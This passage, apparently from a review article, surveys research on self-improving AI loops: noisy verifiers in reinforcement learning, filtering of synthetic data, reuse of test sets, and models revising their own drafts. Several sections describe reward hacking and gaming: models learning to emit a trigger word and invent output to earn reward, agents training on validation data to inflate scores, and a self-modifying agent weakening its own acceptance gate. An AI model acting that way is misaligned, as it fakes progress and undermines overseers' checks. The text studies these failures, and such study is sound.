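Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems with no such penalty. They treated a test suite's results as correct and flipped them at random at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 training steps per run. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems on its first attempt.

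| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the theory at every level of J tested. The collapse at J = −0.1 may be partly due to a length limit. The training software gave no reward to answers that exceeded the limit, and failing models may write longer answers, which would add false negatives and lower J further.

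The experiments give less support to the claim that noise changes only the speed of learning. After 1,410 steps, the runs with J at 0.3 were still five or six points behind the run with a perfect verifier. They might have caught up later or levelled off lower. The researchers say they remain agnostic about the final values.

The two runs with J at 0.3 also differed from each other, and the one without false negatives did worse. Rad and colleagues explain this by citing their proof that, late in training, errors die out faster when the verifier makes no false negatives, but that would imply the opposite result. The full equation does explain the difference. With only 12.8% of answers right, J/σ is about 2.3 times as large for the verifier that makes only false negatives, because the other verifier accepts 70% of wrong answers, which adds much more noise when most answers are wrong. The order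 reverses once accuracy passes 50%, but neither run came near that. The factor of 2.3 is rough because this calculation treats all problems as equally hard.

A single average J can also hide large differences between problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment that flipped the rewards for whole questions instead of single answers. On a flipped question the verifier rewards only wrong answers, so J is −1 there, even if the average over all questions is positive. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. What it learned on the other questions probably carried over, which an equation for one question at a time cannot represent. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped, although the average J was 0.4.

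### Retraining on what the verifier accepts

In some loops that don't use rewards, the model generates data, a verifier discards part of it, and the model trains on the rest. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves where this leads in simple statistical models, the simplest of which estimates a single average.

Suppose a model must learn the average length of a factory's rods. The true average is 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The model's first estimate is the average of 25 measured rods, which has an expected squared error of 1/25, or 0.04. The model then generates a very large number of lengths around this estimate. A verifier discards every length more than 1 cm from its own centre, and the average of the remaining lengths becomes the model's new estimate.

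If the verifier's centre is 10 and the first estimate is 10.5, the filter removes far more lengths above 11 than below 9, so the remaining lengths average about 10.14. Each round removes about 71% of the distance between the estimate and the centre, wherever the centre is. The table shows the expected squared error for four verifiers.

| Round | Centre at 10.0 | Centre at 10.1 | Centre at 10.2 | Centre at 10.3 |
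|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| 2 | below 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.076 |
| In the long run | 0 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |

Filtering helps at first because it lowers variance. The first estimate depends heavily on which 25 rods the model happened to measure, and one round of filtering cuts the resulting variance from 0.04 to about 0.003. But filtering also pulls the estimate towards the verifier's centre. With the centre at 10.1, the error is lowest after round one and then rises slightly. With the centre at 10.2, the error first falls by 40% and later returns to its original level. With the centre at 10.3, even the first round increases the error.

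This can happen even when the verifier's assumptions are true. In all four columns, the true average lies inside the range of lengths the verifier accepts. The loop still ends at the middle of that range, because that is the only point where the filter's upward and downward pulls cancel.

Yi and colleagues prove the same result for linear regression, where a model estimates many coefficients and each direction behaves like the rod example. The estimate converges to the verifier's centre if the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit, but keeps fluctuating around it if that number stays constant. A stricter verifier only moves the estimate to the centre faster. A looser filter that accepted lengths within 2 cm would remove about 23% of the distance per round instead of 71%.

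A filter with only one limit has no centre, and the loop never settles. For example, if the verifier rejects rods that are too short but accepts all longer ones, each round removes the low values and raises the average, and the estimate grows without bound.

We can learn little about variety from the theorem, because it assumes that the model starts with the correct spread of individual rod lengths and restores it every round. If the model also had to estimate the spread from the accepted lengths, the filter would reduce that spread each round. The loop could then produce rods with the right average length but almost no variation.

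### Images and news summaries

Yi and colleagues first checked the regression result in a simulation with a biased verifier. Over 60 rounds, the estimate went to the verifier's centre instead of the true coefficients.

They then trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. A second network, the verifier, scored how real each generated image looked, and the loop kept the top 10% for each digit. Image quality improved quickly and then levelled off, while a loop without the filter degraded badly. They measured quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. The best filtered model reached an FID of 21.17 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

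The improvement came partly from the strongest verifier's training on all 60,000 real images, which let the filter pass on information the generator had never seen. Verifiers trained on fewer images led to an early plateau or a decline. When the generator started with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but did not improve FID.

A second measure shows the effect of the verifier's bias more clearly. In a related set of runs, a loss that reflects how well the model accounts for real test images improved for roughly the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse. It ended near 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real images. FID, however, continued to improve in the later rounds. The verifier rewarded sharp, realistic digits and did nothing to preserve variety, so whether the loop seemed to improve depended on the measure.

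The third experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, to summarise news articles. In each round, the loop kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones and retrained the model on them. Over 15 rounds, the model's score on test articles rose and then levelled off, while a loop without filtering fluctuated around its starting score. The result supports the prediction of early gains but cannot show whether the loop converges to a biased centre, because the filter and the final test used the same word-overlap score.

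Mixing in reference data can make the end point less sensitive to the verifier. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) studies a loop in which people pick one of K outputs and the model retrains on their choices. Without reference data, the loop converges to the outputs that people value most, but a tiny change in those values can move the end point a long way. For example, two kinds of output both remain if people value them equally, but if people come to value one slightly more, the other eventually disappears.

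The loop provably has a single stable end point if reference data make up more than 1 − 1/K of the training mix, where K is the number of outputs people choose from. That means more than half for two outputs and more than three quarters for four. The condition is only sufficient, so smaller shares might also work. With this much reference data, the model stays close to those data and cannot move all the way to what people prefer.

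### Errors that get through every time

The result about J assumes that the verifier's errors are random, so a wrong answer that passes once will probably fail the next time. But a test suite repeats the same errors on every run, so the leap-year parser will pass its five tests however often they are rerun.

Suppose that of every 100 answers a model gives, 50 are right, 40 are wrong in ways the verifier always catches, and 10 are wrong in a way it never catches. The verifier accepts all 50 right answers and 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so its true-positive rate is 1, its false-positive rate is 0.2, and J is 0.8. The loop then discards the rejected answers and retrains the model to produce the accepted kinds in the same proportions. Since 50 of the 60 accepted answers are right, the new model's answers are 83% right and 17% wrong.

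All the remaining wrong answers are of the kind that the verifier never catches. The false-positive rate is now 1 and J is zero, so further filtering changes nothing. If the verifier had instead accepted each wrong answer at random with a chance of 20%, the first round would have looked identical:

| Round | Right, with persistent errors | J | Right, with random errors | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
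| 0 | 50% | 0.8 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 83.3% | 0 | 83.3% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 83.3% | 0 | 96.2% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 83.3% | 0 | 99.2% | 0.8 |

A measurement of J before training could not distinguish these two loops, so a positive J at the start does not guarantee that wrong answers will disappear. J has to stay positive, and the loop itself lowers J by removing the errors that the verifier can catch. This is consistent with the equation of Rad and colleagues, which gives the direction of change at each moment from the value of J at that moment. They also note that the error rates may drift as the model changes.

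The outcome is worse if the verifier also rejects some right answers. If the verifier in the same example accepts only 90% of right answers, J starts at 0.7, and after one round 82% of answers are right. But J is now −0.1, because the remaining wrong answers always pass and right ones sometimes fail. Each later round therefore increases the share of wrong answers, and by round 16 accuracy is below its initial 50%. An experiment that stopped after the first round would show a large improvement and miss the decline.

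In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced such outcomes in real training runs. They trained small models on sums of decimal numbers, where they could compute the true answer, and added errors of their choosing to the verifier. Random errors at moderate rates mostly delayed learning. When the verifier also accepted answers close to the right one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, so almost every answer earned a reward. Accuracy levelled off below what training with a perfect verifier achieved.

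When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write what looked like a program and then make up its output. Accuracy fell less when the word was "Certainly", because the model could put it before a real calculation. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the result depends mainly on how often the model already produces the trigger word and whether answers containing it tend to be right.

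One of their comparisons shows that a verifier with fewer errors at the start can lead to a worse model. They took a verifier that accepted near misses on either side of the right answer and made it accept them on only one side. It then accepted strictly fewer wrong answers and had a higher initial J, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because the rewards pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

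Persistent errors do not always spread. In a trial with real test suites, reported in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the most important factor is whether the model can find and repeat an error. They also note that nobody yet has a theory of such errors comparable to the one for random noise.

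Occasional use of a better verifier can help, but how often it must be used depends on the error. In the example with persistent errors, a new test that caught half of the remaining wrong answers would raise accuracy from 83% to 91%, and then improvement would stop again. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with an exact one at regular intervals. With one exact step in every ten, the errors that had caused plateaus only delayed learning. With the "python" error, training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing this required the exact verifier in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to give right answers alongside it.

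## Proofs about using the same tests again and again

A loop that keeps the highest scorers on a limited number of tests can overfit even when every test is correct and no candidate games the specification.

### The luckiest of a hundred candidates

Suppose a loop produces 100 equally good candidates, each able to solve 60% of the tasks users might set. The verifier scores them without error on 100 tasks drawn at random. The standard error of a score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about five percentage points, so some candidates score 55% and others 65% by luck. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the winner scores about 72%, although its true rate is 60%.

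The loop now makes the winner the parent of 100 new candidates. On fresh tasks the parent would fall back to about 60%, but most loops reuse their tasks. Suppose each new candidate repeats the parent's results on 90 of the 100 tasks and has a new 60% chance of success on each of the other ten. The average child scores about 71%, because it loses a little of the parent's luck. The best of the 100 children scores about 76% and becomes the next parent.

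| Round | Winner's score on the reused tasks | Winner's success rate on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 60% |
| 2 | 76% | 60% |
| 3 | 79% | 60% |
| 4 | 82% | 60% |
| 5 | 85% | 60% |
| 10 | 93% | 60% |

The scores rise quickly and then level off, just as they would if the candidates were improving. The inflated record also hinders real progress, because an unrelated candidate with a true rate of 65% would beat a stored score of 72% only about 6% of the time.

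### When earlier scores shape later candidates

Testing many candidates does much less harm if someone fixes the whole list before seeing any scores. For k such candidates and n tests, the chance that any score misses the true rate by more than ε is at most 2k·e^(−2ε²n). The likely error therefore grows only as √(log k / n). With 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, a single score is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate, and a million scores are all within 3 points.

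The formula adds up the risks for a list of candidates that does not depend on the tests. In a loop, the candidates in round two depend on the scores from round one, and therefore on the particular tests used. Different tests would have led to different candidates, so there is no longer a fixed list whose risks can be added up.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how an entrant in a machine learning competition could exploit this. The entrant submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and then submits their majority answer to each question. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the majority answers score about 61%, by a normal approximation, but would get only 50% on new questions. If the entrant had fixed all 1,001 submissions in advance, every score would have been within 3.6 points of the truth with 95% confidence. With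 k submissions and n questions, the excess from this attack grows as √(k/n), much faster than the √(log k / n) error bound for submissions fixed in advance.

Ordinary data analysis can have the same effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label set by coin flip. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out examples, though its true accuracy was 50%. A held-out set is in effect a set of visible tests once its results guide the search.

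The error from reusing tests depends on how often the search uses earlier scores to choose new candidates, as well as on how many candidates it tests. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) groups queries into batches whose members do not depend on one another's answers. Ten rounds of the 100-candidate loop make 1,000 queries but only ten batches. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which began this line of research, gives a method whose error grows as √(r log k / n) for k queries in r batches on n data points. By this measure, a loop that compares many candidates at once is safer than one that reacts to every score.

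### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues let the analyst do anything with the training set but consult the held-out set only through a program called Thresholdout. When the analyst asks how accurate a classifier is, the program compares the classifier's accuracy on the two sets. If the figures are close, the program returns the training figure, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It also adds noise to the threshold and stops answering when the budget runs out.

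The noise ensures that replacing any one held-out example would barely change the odds of any answer, a property called differential privacy. An analyst who learns almost nothing about individual examples cannot fit a classifier to them. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of queries can be exponential in n, provided that the number that overfit the training set grows more slowly than n². In their simulation, Thresholdout removed the false 63% and still let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 attributes carried a real signal. However, these runs used lower settings than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not cover them.

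The Ladder uses a simpler rule. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the step is 0.05, the published score can change only about 20 times, no matter how many submissions there are.

The proof depends on that limit. A list of the rounds in which the published score changed, with the new values, fully describes what the entrant has learned. Each possible list determines what the entrant would submit next, so one can write down in advance every candidate that could arise. The formula for fixed candidates then applies to this larger set of candidates.

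| Feedback to the loop | Guarantee or risk with n tests and k queries |
|---|---|
| Every score | Error can grow as √(k/n) |
| Thresholdout | k can be exponential in n if fewer than about n² queries overfit |
| Ladder | Error of the published best is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) |

Because of the constants in its bound, the Ladder's proof guarantees the published best score only to within about 16 points with 10,000 tests and 1,000 submissions, even with a well-chosen step. Blum and Hardt also built a version that sets its own step. It held up well against the random-answer attack, but the theorem does not cover it. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition on the website Kaggle, this version gave nearly the same rankings as the ordinary scores. This shows that the rule does little harm, but the contest had little overfitting to prevent.

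Both methods allow so many queries because they reveal little in reply to most of them. In *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) report that a method that must answer every adaptive question accurately can handle about n² questions if it uses random noise and runs in a practical amount of time. They prove that without randomness, an analyst with unlimited computing power can make such a method fail after about n questions. The Ladder uses no randomness but avoids this limit because it tracks only the best score.

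### Which promotions are real

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the counting of histories to self-improving agents. Under their rule, REUSE, the loop learns only which candidate, if any, replaced the current system. It sees no scores. REUSE then divides a total error allowance α over every comparison that could arise. In round t, after p promotions and with K candidates per round, each comparison receives

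δ = α / [t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1)],

where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions. Under its assumptions, every promotion in the whole run is a real improvement with probability at least 1 − α.

The allowance shrinks quickly. With α at 5% and eight candidates per round, δ is about 0.0016 in round one. In round 200, after three promotions, it is about 10^(−17). Suppose the test set has 2,000 tasks, and the candidate and the current system get different results on a tenth of them. To be promoted reliably, a candidate then needs a true advantage of about 2.7 points in round one and about 6.3 points in round 200. Such a loop will tend to settle even if small improvements still exist, because they can no longer pass.

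Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a loop in which a small language model proposed changes to a classifier of forest types. They ran the loop 30 times, for 200 rounds each, and measured true gains on 50,000 separate examples. One of the rules they tested it against follows *PACE* (2026), which limits the error of each decision but not of the whole run. Another splits the error allowance evenly over all 1,600 comparisons, a simple version of the run-level budget in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025).

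| Rule, with 2,000 reused examples | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of eight | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Separate test for each decision | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Even split of the allowance | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

Nearly 20% of the promotions under the first rule were false, yet the rule ended with the same true gain as REUSE. Its score on the reused examples overstated that gain by only 0.43 points. The false promotions were mostly harmless here, and the benefit of REUSE was knowing which promotions to believe. The threshold alone cannot explain REUSE's large lead over the even split, because with eight candidates per round, REUSE's threshold is stricter than the even split's from the tenth round onwards.

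### Limiting what the agent can become

One can restrict the candidates a loop can reach instead of what it learns from its tests. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* when such a restriction is enough. Their theorem is about predictors, programs that assign a label to each input, and it depends on the capacity of the set of predictors an agent could ever adopt.

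Capacity here is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "accept every year from k onwards" can accept or reject any single year, but none can accept 1990 and reject 2000, so their capacity is one. Lookup tables can give any answers to any number of inputs, so the set of all tables has infinite capacity. If a set can label 100 test inputs in every way, some member scores 100% whatever the right answers are, so a perfect score alone is not evidence of learning.

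Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps its learning guarantee if and only if the set of everything it could become has finite capacity. The guarantee is that, whatever the task distribution, the agent can come close to the best predictor in the set using a number of examples that is known in advance.

The proof in one direction uses the standard result that, if the capacity is a finite K, the scores of all members on n examples are simultaneously within roughly √(K/n) of their true rates. Adaptive choice therefore does no harm, because the bound holds whatever order the agent tries the members in and whatever its reasons. For the other direction, suppose the capacity is infinite and the agent has m examples. Take 2m inputs that the set can label in every way, and choose the correct labels by coin flips. Some member labels all of them correctly, but the agent has seen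 at most half of the labels and can only guess the rest, so it errs on at least a quarter of new cases on average. This holds for every m, so no number of examples is always enough.

A limit on capacity has to cover all the versions an agent might become, not just each version separately. An agent that holds one fixed lookup table at a time has zero capacity at every moment, but the set of all tables it might adopt has infinite capacity. Wang and colleagues describe a learner that fits polynomials and raises the degree whenever its measured utility improves. Each increase looks justified, but without a cap on the degree, capacity grows without limit. They compare this to a coding agent that keeps adding templates, memories and planning steps.

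The size of the capacity often matters more than whether it is finite. The set of all programs of up to 10,000 characters is finite, so it satisfies the theorem, but the standard formula requires about 11 million tests to guarantee that all their scores are within five points of the truth. Learning is still possible with infinite capacity. A learner that can reach polynomials of every degree, but requires more evidence for each extra degree, can learn any one of them, though no number of examples set in advance is guaranteed to be enough.

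### The two gates

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule with two gates. The capacity gate rejects any change that takes the agent outside a set of predictors chosen before anyone looks at the validation data (the examples used to compare versions). The validation gate requires the measured error to fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest gap between measured and true error that is likely anywhere in the set, and τ is the minimum reduction in true error wanted.

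If ε is two points and τ is one, the measured error must fall by five points for a change to be accepted. The old version's true error could be two points lower than measured and the new version's two points higher, which still leaves a true improvement of one point. An agent that starts with 40% error, in a set whose best member has 10%, can therefore accept at most 30 changes. The loop settles, and with high probability every accepted change is a real improvement.

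It may settle too early. A candidate that is truly eight points better could score only four points better in testing and fail the gate. In Moser and colleagues' terms, the rule is sound but far from complete. An ε of two points requires roughly 2,500 validation examples per unit of capacity, ignoring constant factors. The theorem compares the final predictor only with others in the last class the agent adopted, so the agent may never use a much better class in the permitted set.

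The agent can reuse the same validation examples indefinitely, as long as nobody uses them to adjust the permitted set or the margins. Both gates must also be beyond the agent's control. An agent that can rewrite its acceptance rule may have a reason to weaken it, and any gate added to protect that rule would need protection too. Wang and colleagues say they have not fully solved this problem.

### Independent tests and ordinary behaviour

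All these proofs assume that the tests are independent random draws from the tasks that matter, and that those tasks do not change. Software tests rarely meet these conditions, because programmers choose them by hand, as with the five date tests, and next month's bug reports may differ from last month's. The proofs' guarantees then cover only tasks like those in the test set.

Studies of image recognition suggest that this assumption can matter more than reuse. When researchers built new test sets for two heavily used benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3–15% on one and 11–14% on the other. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that slight differences between the old and new images explain most of the fall. The models' rankings stayed largely the same, which would be unlikely if the top models had led only because they overfitted.

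Other evidence indicates that ordinary behaviour is far from the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting, although entrants repeatedly saw their scores. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose training settings by their test-set scores. This inflated accuracy, but usually by less than other sources of randomness, and it barely changed the rankings. However, each search compared only 30 random settings, so the experiment measured the effect of selection, not adaptive search.

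Several explanations could be true at once. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so they differ less than 100 independent candidates would. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a third explanation, that successful strategies are short. They had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, and scores on the validation and held-out data stayed close. A second agent then received only the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens (word fragments). It matched the first agent's result, within a 5% tolerance, in 38 of 41 cases. A short description can hold few details of particular validation examples.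 But with 5,000 examples, the bound for 32 tokens still allows a gap of about 20 points between the scores, because it counts every possible string of tokens.

Telling the agent only whether each model beat the previous best gave a tighter guarantee. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the first best score is within 2.4 points of its true value and the seventh is within 4.7. The agents did as well with this single bit of feedback as with full scores.

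These reassuring results come mostly from test sets with thousands of examples. Agents that rewrite their own harness often work with far fewer tasks, and researchers have measured overfitting in such agents. With 500 tests, the measured scores of even 1,000 candidates fixed in advance could be off by up to about 10 points at 95% confidence.

The gap between validation and held-out results also depends on agents' instructions and access to data. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score whatever it took, validation results beat held-out results by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Many of those agents had trained on the validation examples, which is closer to gaming than to the accidental overfitting of the 100-candidate loop. A fresh agent with a 128-token description failed to reproduce the gains at every one of those 38 checkpoints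 and at six of the other 64.

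## Experiments in which a model revises its own work

According to the proofs, a loop can settle, cycle or get worse, depending on probabilities that can only be found by experiment. In the simplest experiments, the model's weights and the code around it stay fixed, and in each round the model is given its last draft and asked for a better one. These experiments differ mainly in what information the model receives between drafts.

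### Revision without outside feedback

DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, asked three small models to improve their own answers for ten rounds. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of the 144 runs, the model saw only its previous answer. In the other half, it also received one outside check at round three, such as a calculation or a factual lookup.

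The main measure was normalised edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one draft into the next, divided by the text's length. Without a check, the average fell from 0.193 in rounds one and two to 0.087 in rounds six and seven, a decline of 55%.

| Model | Rounds 1–2 | Rounds 6–7 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.143 | 0.023 | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.172 | 0.071 | 59% |
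| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.265 | 0.167 | 37% |

Claude's drafts had almost stopped changing by then, but Gemini was still rewriting about a sixth of its text each round. Only nine of the 24 unchecked GPT-4o-mini runs ever averaged less than 0.05 over three rounds. Most of these loops slowed down without reaching a fixed point.

Accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed level or fell slightly, so the smaller edits did not mean that the answers were improving. Edit distance counts changed characters regardless of meaning, so it can fall in the same way whether a loop settles on a right answer or a wrong one. If a 200-character answer ends with "17 × 24 = 418", correcting the result to 408 changes one character, a distance of 0.005, while rewording the whole explanation but keeping the wrong result might give a distance of 0.4.

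The effect of the outside check is hard to interpret for the same reason. Edit distance rose 28%, from 0.148 at round two to 0.190 at round four, just after the check. DeVilling takes this as a sign that outside evidence restarts genuine revision. But a model that has just received new text will probably work it into its answer even if the answer was already right, and the paper reports no matching gain in accuracy.

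*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tracked revision over up to five rounds on a question-answering benchmark, using a measure based on the correct answers. Models that revised their own answers gained little after the first round. Showing a model a fresh answer, either its own or another model's, sometimes led to a larger gain in the first round but no lasting progress, even though the two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions. This agrees with the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), which found no earlier work in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers improved them on general tasks, while correction worked well with reliable outside feedback.

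### A stronger model polishing abstracts

A newer model gave a more favourable result on a different kind of task. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 polish the abstracts of 50 machine learning papers for ten rounds, with instructions to keep every claim and number. They ran the loop once with ordinary random sampling and once at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness.

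At temperature zero, every abstract reached a round that left it unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. With random sampling, 47 of the 50 abstracts reached such a round, but only 28 were unchanged in the final round. One unchanged round is therefore weak evidence of a fixed point when outputs are random. The late edits were tiny, however, with an average distance of 0.0055.

Wu and colleagues also asked a Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to compare versions of ten abstracts from the temperature-zero runs. It chose the final version every time. Its average rating for conciseness rose from 3.9 to 5.0 out of 5, and it gave every version full marks for technical accuracy. But there is no answer key for good style, and one language model may prefer the same style as another. The abstracts were finished work by human researchers, so they probably contained few errors to fix.

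The two experiments are compatible because a model can tighten a sentence using only the text itself, but to correct a sum it has to detect the mistake it made the first time.

Repeated rewriting does not always settle either. Gurkan and colleagues cite a study of refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) in which, under some prompts, the code alternated between a few variants indefinitely.

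### Revision with an exact list of errors

If a loop with outside feedback fails, the cause may be the feedback or the model's use of it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ruled out the feedback as the cause by using rules that a program can check completely, such as an exact word count or a required word at the end of a certain sentence. Nineteen models wrote short texts under these rules, and after each draft the program listed every remaining violation. The experiment included three kinds of task, with 480 of each, and models could revise each text up to eight times.

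| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

With the two strongest models, the loop almost always ended with a correct text, but weaker models often got stuck. Of the runs that failed to reach an exact length, 55% ended with three identical drafts in a row and another 14% ended in a repeating cycle. The model received a correct report that its text was, say, 12 words too long, and returned the same text. Unlike counterexample-guided synthesis, an ordinary revision prompt does not forbid such repeats.

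The models differed in how they carried out a correction. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, typically left the length unchanged whether it was asked to delete ten words or add twenty. Size alone does not explain the differences in performance, since Llama 3.1 8B did better than Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large. Neither does the quality of the first draft. When Jiang and colleagues gave Llama and three other small models the same first drafts, Llama's success rate on the exact-length tasks was still 42 to 77 percentage points higher than the others'.

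Models might repeat themselves because the conversation still contains their earlier drafts. To test this, the researchers took runs that had started repeating and deleted everything except the task, the current draft and the latest error report. On exact-length tasks, this made Llama 42 percentage points more likely to leave the fixed point on its next draft, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more likely. It helped them much less in reaching a correct answer, with final success rising by only 11 and 5 points. With some other models and tasks, deleting the history made repetition more common.

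### Revising software patches

In those writing tasks, the checker covers the whole specification, which software tests do not. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, who proved the ceiling theorem discussed earlier, also ran coding agents on 55 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the SWE-bench benchmark. The agents had four rounds per bug. The researchers compared two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, under three conditions:

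- Independent: each round starts without any information about the previous attempt.
- Blind: the agent sees its previous patch.
- Diagnostic: the agent sees its previous patch and which of the target tests still fail.

With five runs of each combination, this made 1,650 runs.

The benchmark's official software grades only the final patch, so the researchers wrote their own scorer to grade every round. Before using it, they tested it on 50 patches known to be correct, and it rejected 23. Without this check, they would have blamed the models for failures on nearly half the tasks, and agents in the diagnostic condition would have used their rounds trying to fix failures that even a correct patch produces. The researchers traced the problem to five causes, fixed the two that affected several tasks, and rebuilt the task set around repositories the scorer could handle. The resulting tasks are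 probably easier than the benchmark as a whole.

They then measured how much each round added to the best score so far, where the score is the share of tests passed:

| Round | Gain with Haiku | Gain with Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 9.7 points | 15.6 points |
| Third | 3.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Fourth | 3.3 points | 2.9 points |

At most 2.9% of rounds lowered the score, so extra rounds were mostly wasteful rather than harmful. Depending on the condition, Sonnet, the stronger model, passed every test on 71–75% of tasks, and Haiku did so on 29–38%.

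The type of feedback had no detectable effect, but the experiment had only an 11% chance of detecting a difference of the size observed. The result is therefore no reason to think that agents gain nothing from seeing failed tests. A reliable experiment would need seven to nine times as many tasks.

The shrinking gains are also weaker evidence of a ceiling than they appear. The loop stopped working on a task once it passed, so later rounds included only the tasks still unsolved. Suppose half the tasks have a 50% chance of being solved in any round and the other half have no chance. Even if the agent's ability stayed the same and each attempt was independent, with no revision, successive rounds would solve 25%, 17% and 10% of the remaining tasks.

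Something like this probably happened here. Among 275 Sonnet runs, the number that could still improve fell from 113 to 49 over the later rounds. Most of the 30 combinations of model, condition and run failed 23 of the 55 tasks, and at least one task went unsolved by all 30 in every round. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose an experiment that would avoid it by keeping the same tasks and running every round, even after a success.

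How long an agent keeps improving also depends on the model. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) compared models trained to reason at length before answering with models that answer more directly. With feedback from running the code, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept solving more problems over several rounds, while the more direct DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often levelled off after one or two. All four were left with harder problems as the rounds went on, so that alone does not easily explain the difference.

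An agent can also discard a failed program and start again. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested seven models and found that whether repair or a fresh attempt works better depends on the model. Failures were hardest to repair when the program ran but gave a wrong result. An error message from a crash often points to the faulty line, but a wrong result shows only that the model's reasoning failed somewhere.

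In the SWE-bench Lite runs, the tests that guided the diagnostic condition also determined the final score. Other experiments directly address whether such gains carry over to hidden tests.

### Models that edit their own instructions

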